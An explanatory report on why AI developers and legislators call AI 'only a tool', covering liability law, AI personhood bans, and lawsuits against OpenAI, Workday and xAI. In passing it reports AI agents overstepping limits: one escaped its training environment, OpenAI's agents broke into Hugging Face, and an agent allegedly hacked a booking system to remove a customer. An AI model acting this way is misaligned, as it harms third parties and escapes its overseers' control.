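# Commercial and legal motives behind insisting that AI is only a tool

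## What people mean when they say AI is only a tool

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that followed it answer questions in fluent prose, hold long conversations and increasingly carry out work for people. Many of the people who build such systems, and many who write laws about them, insist that they are only tools, with no agency, interests or standing of their own. This report calls that view the tool framing.

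The companies that build AI systems stand to gain if courts, legislators and the public think of their products as tools, and critics believe this explains much of the appeal of saying that AI is only a tool. Defenders reply that describing AI this way keeps people answerable for what machines do and protects those who might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a mind. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because "only a tool" can mean at least four different things.

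### Four claims in one phrase

As a description, "AI is only a tool" means that the system has no goals of its own. A calculator, for example, computes what someone enters and otherwise does nothing. Whether the same is true of a given AI system depends on how it works and on what counts as having a goal. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step direction, chooses many of its intermediate goals itself, though a person usually sets the final one. An agent may therefore have no final goals of its own and still do things that nobody told it to do.

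The phrase can also mean that the system has no conscious experience. This claim matters a great deal morally, because a thing without such experience is unlikely to be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake.

Lawyers and legislators tend to mean something else, that an AI system is property rather than a legal person. A legal person is an entity that the law lets hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. Whether an AI system should be one does not follow from whether it has a mind, since companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and dogs, which feel a good deal, are property.

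Finally, some people mean it as a design rule that engineers should build AI as a tool. The rule leaves open what current systems are like. Some campaigners for limits on AI development support it because they expect that AI will not stay a tool unless governments intervene.

Suppose a software engineer leaves an AI agent running overnight to fix a bug. In the morning she finds that it tried two approaches, dropped both, and wrote a test nobody had requested before settling on a third approach. She would say that it was pursuing a goal and choosing how to reach it, so she rejects the description, at least in its strong form. She is quite sure that it felt nothing, and she has no doubt that it is somebody's property. She also hopes the next version will need even less supervision, which conflicts with a strict reading of the design rule. She could honestly say that AI is only a tool or that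 it is more than one, depending on which of these meanings she had in mind.

### A creature, a hammer and a faceless entity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The Advocate, an LGBTQ+ magazine, that the biggest misconception about AI is confusion over whether it is a tool or a creature. He called ChatGPT "clearly a tool" in the interview, which people were discussing online by early March 2024. He allowed that tools carry risks too, of a different kind, but thought it "great that what we're building is like a tool", because people with better tools do surprising things. He was describing one product and approving of its design, and he said nothing about feeling or law. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sees AI As A Powerful Tool* nevertheless explained "creature" to its readers as a thing "with its own consciousness", an idea that appears nowhere in the words it quoted from him.

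In *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Is Building AI “Creatures”*, Christian noticed a different shift in the same answer, from ChatGPT in particular to "what we're building" in general. He also made an early version of the critics' complaint, writing that the tool story was "a convenient narrative" when people feared for their jobs, because a tool helps workers while an autonomous entity replaces them. A few months earlier, Altman had been predicting that AI would soon be able to replace the median human worker.

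Altman has since continued to describe AI in the terms used for tools. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, compared what people will do with AI to what they could do with steam engines or electricity, and warned of a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. But he also expected AI's "emergent behaviors" to become harder and harder to predict, which seems to fit the comparison with steam engines less well.

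Cody Maynard, a Republican state representative in Oklahoma, compares AI to a tool to make a legal point. He filed a bill to deny AI personhood, as Idaho, Utah and North Dakota had already done, and argued that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that he had heard of people trying to marry AI companions and saw widespread confusion about sentience, but that the bill's main purpose was to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

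Pope Leo XIV reasons similarly about responsibility, but from more premises. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools and not persons. His reason, quoted from his own encyclical, was that AI systems undergo no experiences, have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He also warned that granting them rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity. His view that the decisive question about AI is what purpose it should serve resembles the design rule. Although he called AI a tool, he asked for shared standards, independent supervision and remedies for harm, and wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human control.

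The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, was present. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) reprinted the Pope's five points in English and endorsed all of them, so the framing has supporters among people with little sympathy for the developers.

### Suleyman's case against seemingly conscious AI

The most developed argument comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who was running Microsoft's AI division when he published it on his personal site in August 2025. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) discusses "seemingly conscious AI", a system that has all the outward signs of consciousness while "internally it is blank". Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary being of this kind, which they call a zombie. Suleyman regards the question of whether any AI really is conscious as a distraction for now, because people will act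 on what they perceive. He thinks there is no evidence of consciousness in today's systems, and he borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's remark that simulating a storm does not make it rain inside the computer.

Such a system, he argues, needs no scientific breakthrough. Fluent language and an engaging personality already exist. A long memory would let the system refer back to earlier conversations, so that users feel they are talking to the same someone each time. If it also remembers the preferences it has expressed and stays consistent with them, it can start to make claims about what it likes, what a past conversation felt like and, in time, what makes it suffer. Together these would give it an apparent sense of self. Developers could then train it towards several objectives at once, so that it seems to have desires (curiosity is his first example), and let it set goals and use software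 with few approvals. Most of this requires only access to a large existing model, instructions in plain English and ordinary code, and he expected the rest to mature within two or three years. Seemingly conscious AI will therefore exist only if someone deliberately builds it, which anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could do.

Suleyman thinks a convincing illusion of consciousness matters because consciousness is a large part of why people have moral and legal protections. He argues that once a machine says persuasively that it suffers, some of its users will believe it and campaign for its legal protection. One survey he cites lists 22 theories of consciousness, and the science of detecting it in machines has hardly begun, so nobody will be able to refute these users decisively. He foresees a bitter new political division, deeper dependence among vulnerable users, and less attention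 to the welfare of humans and animals. He therefore calls model welfare, the study of whether AI systems could be moral patients and what their makers should do about it, "both premature, and frankly dangerous".

If the science of detecting consciousness is in its infancy, the absence of evidence for machine consciousness does not show very much. This does not weaken Suleyman's prediction about campaigns, which depends only on what people will come to believe. But his flat statement that AIs "cannot be people – or moral beings" needs support that the prediction does not provide.

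He therefore asks companies not to claim that their systems are conscious or encourage the idea. He wants them to agree on a definition of what AIs are and are not, and to share methods for steering users away from the illusion of consciousness. He also wants designers to go beyond a stock disclaimer and build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits, perhaps as a legal requirement. In his view, an AI should present itself only as an AI, and should not claim to feel shame or jealousy or to want to live free of human beings.

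Suleyman, who had earlier built a companion chatbot called Pi, wants AI to have what he calls "Personality without personhood". He writes that he is "fixated on building the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable". He considers memory, goal-setting and autonomy desirable when handled with care, even though they help create the illusion, because an AI that remembers and can do things is more useful to people. Of the four claims, he asserts that present systems feel nothing, that AI should have no legal standing as a person, and that companies should build it to serve. He does not claim that it will have no goals. He does not call AI a tool himself, and mentions those who see it as one as just one of several camps in the public. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported that later in 2025 he brought the same ideal of service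 to a new Microsoft team working towards "humanist superintelligence".

### Human control is a different claim

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. It opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control, and gives this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This emphasis on human control resembles the tool framing, but neither the opening paragraphs nor the passages reporters quoted call AI a tool. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the promise that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and notes that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent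 escaped from the closed environment in which it was training. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a more telling line, that even with perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims match what people want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Being a tool is different from being under human control. People who insist on controlling something concede that it might otherwise act on its own, which is why nobody insists on it for a hammer. People can also control things that are not tools, as a civilian government controls its army. Something can also be a tool without its users controlling what it does. A self-driving car may be a tool in the sense that it is property and feels nothing, yet its passengers leave the driving decisions to it.

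The statement came at the end of a month in which AI leaders had argued publicly about the same issue. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He thought those who held this view saw the change as inevitable, not as good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published the lecture on OpenAI's site on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), marked as his own opinion. A week earlier, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as the only possible outcome, and still preferred it to extinction.

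In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that some staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thought humanity would and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. She also cited his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

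Amodei disputed the account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found his reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, thought the Axios report conflated delegating decisions within a task, as he was doing with his coding assistant while he wrote, with giving up control of society. He also doubted that any of the companies had a workable plan for staying in charge of a superintelligence. This dispute is separate from the question of whether AI is only a tool. Its participants disagree about how much authority people should give to AI, and someone could hold almost any view on that while believing that AI feels nothing and belongs to its owner.

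### The charge and the reply

Critics say the tool framing serves AI developers' interests on liability, rights and regulation. If a chatbot is a tool, then harm done with it looks like the user's doing, and the developer can plead misuse by arguing that it neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen that use. Property that feels nothing also has no claim against a company that copies, alters, sells or deletes it, so a developer that persuades the public that its AI is such property avoids a potentially expensive question about rights. (Not every developer does this; Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as open.) Finally, critics say that a tool sounds like something existing law can handle. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* shows the kind of reasoning they have in mind, though the relevant passage uses a similar comparison instead of the word "tool". It describes a school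 of thought on which AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, and concludes that almost all uses of today's systems should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens".

Defenders reply that humans have to answer for what machines do. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, told SAN that if a self-driving car were a person, its victims might be unable to hold the company that made it liable. Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami likewise feared that the builders of a program with legal personhood could disclaim responsibility for what it did. Defenders also argue that telling users plainly what a chatbot is may spare some of them harm. People easily attribute human traits to a machine that talks, a habit called anthropomorphism, and Suleyman mentions users who believe that their chatbot is God or who have fallen hopelessly in love with it.

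The charge is mostly about motives and the reply is mostly about effects, so both could be correct. A company may say AI is only a tool because saying so is profitable, and the claim may still be true and useful. But the two sides expect the claim to have opposite effects on liability. Maynard wants AI classed with hammers so that companies will pay for accidents. The critics expect the comparison to protect companies, since a person who hits someone with a hammer usually can't blame the manufacturer.

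## How legal categories decide who pays for harm

A hammer's manufacturer may still have to pay if the head flies off the handle and injures someone. Liability depends on whether the injury came from how a person used the hammer or how the company made it.

AI systems raise the same problem with more possible answers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a user in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. Responsibility for an act like this could fall on the user, the company that customised the agent, the cloud provider or the maker of the underlying model. Who pays depends largely on whether a court sees the agent as the user's tool, a service, a product, something like an employee, or a legal person.

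### One injury, five classifications

This example and its figures are invented. A caterer has an AI agent plan a wedding menu and order the food, and tells it that one guest has a severe peanut allergy. A sauce is out of stock, so the agent orders another that contains peanuts. The caterer never reads the order confirmation, which lists the change. The guest survives with a lasting injury and losses of $1,000,000. A court puts 30% of the blame on the caterer for not checking and attributes the other 70% to the agent's error. In this example, the caterer has good insurance, and each party pays only for the share it is legally responsible for unless a legal category has its own rule.

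If the agent counts as the caterer's instrument, the guest can sue the caterer for negligence. She must prove that the caterer owed her reasonable care, fell short of it and caused the injury by doing so. The caterer can reply that a careful professional would have trusted the agent, or that the guest was careless herself. If the guest wins, she collects $300,000. Nobody is liable for the remaining $700,000, because an instrument cannot be at fault. A stricter court might treat the agent's order as the caterer's own act and make the caterer pay the full $1,000,000, but the developer would still pay nothing.

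If the agent is a service, its provider has to take reasonable care in supplying it. The guest must prove that the developer was careless, perhaps because it never tested how the agent handled allergies or ignored reports of similar mistakes. Much of the evidence she needs is in the developer's files. The developer can answer that it took the precautions usual in the industry, or that it owed no duty to a stranger it never dealt with. If she succeeds, the developer pays $700,000 and the caterer $300,000. If she fails, she receives only the caterer's $300,000. With a 40% chance of proving carelessness, her claim against the developer is worth $280,000 on average, before legal costs.

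Under strict product liability, a maker pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if the maker was careful. The guest would not need to prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. She would probably allege a design defect, which is a flaw in how the product was conceived rather than a fault in one unit. An agent that swaps ingredients without checking them against a known allergy seems a fair candidate. The developer can deny that this is a defect, or argue that the caterer used the agent in a way nobody could reasonably foresee.

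Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new law on defective products, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. The developer would therefore owe the guest the whole $1,000,000, and could try to recover $300,000 from the caterer if national law allowed it. A court applying comparative fault, which divides damages according to each party's share of the blame, might instead order the developer to pay $700,000 and the caterer $300,000. The EU directive does allow a reduction when the careless user is also the victim. If the caterer had eaten the sauce and suffered the same injury, a court could have reduced her award for her own fault, for example to $700,000.

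A court could also treat the AI agent like an employee or a legal agent, someone who acts on behalf of a principal. Employers and other principals often have to pay for wrongs people commit while working for them, a rule called vicarious liability. The guest would have to show that the AI agent was doing the caterer's work and that its mistake would count as a wrong if an employee had made it. The caterer could reply that the agent had gone far outside its task. If that defense fails, she owes $700,000 for the agent's error on top of her own $300,000.

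Finally, the AI agent might be a legal person, a status the European Parliament once floated for robots as "electronic personhood". The guest would sue the agent itself and prove its fault, and it could raise the same defences as any other defendant. It would owe her $700,000 but has only $50,000. With the caterer's $300,000, she would collect $350,000 and bear the remaining $650,000 of the loss herself. A legislature could improve this result by requiring AI persons to carry insurance.

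| The AI agent is treated as | The guest must prove | Caterer pays | Developer pays | AI pays | Guest collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instrument | The caterer's carelessness | $300,000 | $0 | – | $300,000 |
| A service | Carelessness by the caterer and by the developer | $300,000 | $700,000, or $0 if she cannot prove its carelessness | – | $1,000,000 or $300,000 |
| A product (EU rule) | A defect that caused the injury | $0 to the guest | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
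| An employee or legal agent | A wrong committed in the caterer's work | $1,000,000 | $0 | – | $1,000,000 |
| A legal person | Fault by the caterer and by the AI | $300,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $350,000 |

The developer pays nothing whether its system is treated as a mere instrument or as a person, so a company worried only about this lawsuit would be content with either. The guest does slightly worse if the system is an instrument, because an instrument has no $50,000 for the guest to collect. Laws that deny AI personhood, such as the one Maynard proposed in Oklahoma, therefore make companies pay only if courts go on to treat AI as a product or a service rather than as the user's instrument.

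### Two meanings of "tool"

Calling AI a "tool" helps the developer if the word means something the user controls, because whoever controls a thing is normally responsible for what it does. But if the word means something manufactured, it exposes the developer to strict liability.

A user controls most tools, but a manufacturer designed them. If a circular saw cuts someone, a court can ask whether the carpenter using it was careless and also whether the blade had an adequate guard. So calling AI a tool doesn't take it outside product law. The word protects a developer only when people take it to mean that the user is in control and forget that somebody designed the AI.

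American politicians who want AI companies to pay for harm readily call AI a tool. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary of a liability bill, begins by referring to "artificial intelligence (AI) tools". In the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley asks why AI should be treated differently when parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car.

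"Service" is a more useful word than "tool" for a company that wants to avoid product liability law. Altman has called ChatGPT a tool, but in lawsuits over harm to users, OpenAI describes it in its filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agrees, the product claims may fail. The question remains unsettled, although a federal judge allowed product claims over another company's chatbot to proceed in 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026).

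### Software becomes a product in the European Union

The EU has largely settled by statute whether software counts as a product. In the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council list software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. Under Recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*). *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) notes that the rules also cover software supplied as a service, so a company cannot avoid them merely by running its model on its own servers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

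A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but has several kinds of help:

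- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

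The company may rebut each presumption. The last one matters most for AI because an outsider can rarely show why a large model produced a particular output. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a group representing business interests, asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply these presumptions.

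Manufacturers can still argue that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. This rules out much of the defence for a developer that hosts a model and revises it every few weeks. A second defence, which may prove more valuable, applies if a company proves that the objective state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers often say that they cannot predict everything a model will do, and some will surely use this defence. But a general inability to predict a model's behaviour doesn't show that nobody could have found a specific flaw by testing for it. Member states may also exclude the defence for particular kinds of product.

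The directive also prevents companies from limiting these claims by contract. Terms of service that make the user responsible for everything an agent does would not defeat the injured guest's claim, or the caterer's own claim if she had been hurt instead.

Its main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if the caterer's agent had sent $1,000,000 to a fraudster, she would have no claim under these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this gap and reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client. A business that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, so it is strictly liable for injuries even though it didn't build the agent.

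The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction added to the text. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December to pass national laws, and several have been slow to do so. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs and eight other countries had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), which has followed the process since. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament still had no government bill to consider (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).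 The delay matters because a directive works through national law, and an injured person generally cannot sue a company on the directive alone.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims over AI. It would have helped people whose cases fall outside product law, including some who had lost only money. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, one of those members, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody calls innovative. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe already had a full set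 of rules in its AI Act. That act regulates how companies build and supply AI and sets fines for breaches, but those fines do not compensate the people harmed.

The same report notes that Altman had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so he may have expected new rules anyway. Still, his proposal doesn't fit well with the idea that developers always want users to pay for harm.

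### Mobley v. Workday

American law has no general statute of this kind. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying current law are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness, as in the service version of the caterer's case. This may be easier than it appears, since, as Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out, a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light without examining its software.

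The most advanced test of the legal-agent category is a hiring lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a maker of recruitment software, in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI tools and was rejected every time, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The main federal discrimination laws he relied on apply to employers, and Workday was not the employer. Workday asked the court to dismiss the case for this reason, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

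Workday also argued that it simply provided a tool that applied the employers' own criteria, a point the law firm Seyfarth highlights in its account of the case. This argument used the tool framing in its control sense, and it failed. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates, and that its software was "participating in the decision-making process". She relied on an older rule that an agent may itself be liable when an employer delegates such functions to it. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* traces that rule to a federal appeals court.

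The agent in this reasoning is Workday itself, not its software, so the result differs from the caterer's case, where the AI was the agent and the developer paid nothing. Agency law can make a developer liable when the developer itself does the customer's job.

Lin ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the plaintiffs to argue that apparently neutral software had unequal effects. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim as a group. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software used signs such as gaps in employment to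 screen out disabled people.

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to proceed as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that customers switch on and configure the features and that their recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the disputed features as from 112 that had. If correct, that comparison would weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it has little bearing on whether Workday was acting as an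 agent where employers did use the features. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S.2937), a bill now in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or selling a product that was dangerous when sold. They would have to show that their claim was more likely true than not, and that the developer's conduct or product was a sufficiently direct ("proximate") cause of the harm.

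The bill therefore imposes less strict liability than the product label suggests. A claim over careless design still depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, and only the last of the four grounds comes close to the strict rule in the caterer's example. Even that ground is limited where a deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, made a major unauthorised change. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, nevertheless warns that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

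Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that, under the bill, deployers could also be liable if they misused a system or changed it without permission, but could ask a court to drop them from a case when the developer was available and solvent. This would direct many claims to the developer. The bill would also cover harm from before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, which the firm thinks may raise questions of fairness and due process. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

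Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but Longterm Wiki's *S.2937* still lists it as a proposal referred to the Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

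## The defence that the user misused the tool

Even if a court treats an AI system as a product, its developer can still argue that the product was sound and somebody misused it, which lawyers call the misuse defence. A developer can make this argument without using the word "tool", but it likewise assumes that a person controls a passive instrument. AI companies have used this defence to blame users for a teenager's death, sexual images and copied song lyrics. Courts have mostly been unreceptive when the AI itself generated the harmful material, although few of their rulings are final.

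### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Carrier Management (2025). Their case is mainly about ChatGPT's design. They allege, in Mondaq's summary, that it failed to disengage when it should have, and that features meant to keep users engaged conflicted with OpenAI's own safety rules.

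OpenAI denied responsibility in the answer it filed that November. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's argument that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", possible factors included "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also cited terms of use forbidding people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said Raine had suicidal thoughts before he ever used the chatbot. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

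OpenAI's list of five kinds of wrong use is partly routine, since American defendants usually plead every defence they might need. But "unforeseeable" matters most, because in California misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a court can therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. If the maker could have foreseen the misuse, the jury applies comparative fault instead. For example, if a jury set damages at $1,000,000 and assigned the user 40% of the blame for foreseeable misuse, the maker would owe $600,000. The maker would owe nothing if the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm.

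Foreseeability also affects whether the design was defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the California Supreme Court, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect when they use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A family suing over a chatbot might well prefer the second test, because ordinary consumers have only vague expectations of how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, and the developer holds most of the evidence about safer designs.

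The terms of use are an awkward basis for a misuse defence, because OpenAI will struggle to call a use unforeseeable after forbidding it. The ban could still support the lesser argument that Raine shared the blame, though a jury may give little weight to terms that a 16-year-old clicked through.

The hundred-odd referrals to crisis resources help OpenAI more, because they are evidence that its safeguards worked at least some of the time. Together with Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, they also support the argument that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But the family can cite the same referrals, which suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger and that the conversations continued anyway.

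### Chatbot cases before American courts

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The proceeding is officially called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). A month later, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counted only ten suits in the initial batch. The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and concern GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model (Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*). Some plaintiffs have lost relatives, while others say ChatGPT harmed them directly by reinforcing their delusions (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability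 Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)).

These orders settle only where and how the cases will proceed. They contain no finding that ChatGPT was defective, and Mondaq notes that in *Raine* the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026 (Tech Justice Law (2026)), the same week eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

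The misuse defence is harder to sustain against a group of similar cases. OpenAI might persuade a jury that one user behaved in an extraordinary way, but it will have more trouble if a dozen people describe similar conversations. But the suits contain allegations rather than proof, and even several dozen cases would involve a tiny share of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

OpenAI, which calls ChatGPT a service, can also cite the *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court ruled that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against their owners go ahead. A similar ruling on ChatGPT would not end the argument over misuse, because a negligence claim also depends on what harm a careful company would have foreseen.

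In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed her product claims for design defect and failure to warn to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. Reports of the ruling conflict, as the National Law Review says she held the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq describes that question as still open. Conway also kept Google and Character's two founders in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia.

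Character Technologies relied more on free speech than on misuse, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death. *Garcia* therefore shows that such claims can survive an early challenge, but it gives little indication of whether developers would lose at trial.

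### Grok and the pen

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. An X account that often promotes Musk's companies wrote that blaming Grok was like "blaming a pen", since the person holding it decides what to write. Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

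A pen contributes nothing to the meaning of what its owner writes, whereas Grok generated a picture from a user's short request, often submitted with a photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the images of adults may have been lawful, but it is hard to attribute so many images to a few people who got past good safeguards. Later that month X restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people, a kind of control that a pen manufacturer does not have over pens it has already sold.

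On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users in federal court in Texas. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* suggests that no AI laboratory had done this before. xAI opened its complaint with Musk's January post, called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", and alleged that the user had broken its terms to create illegal material. According to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026), xAI also alleged a scheme "to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends".

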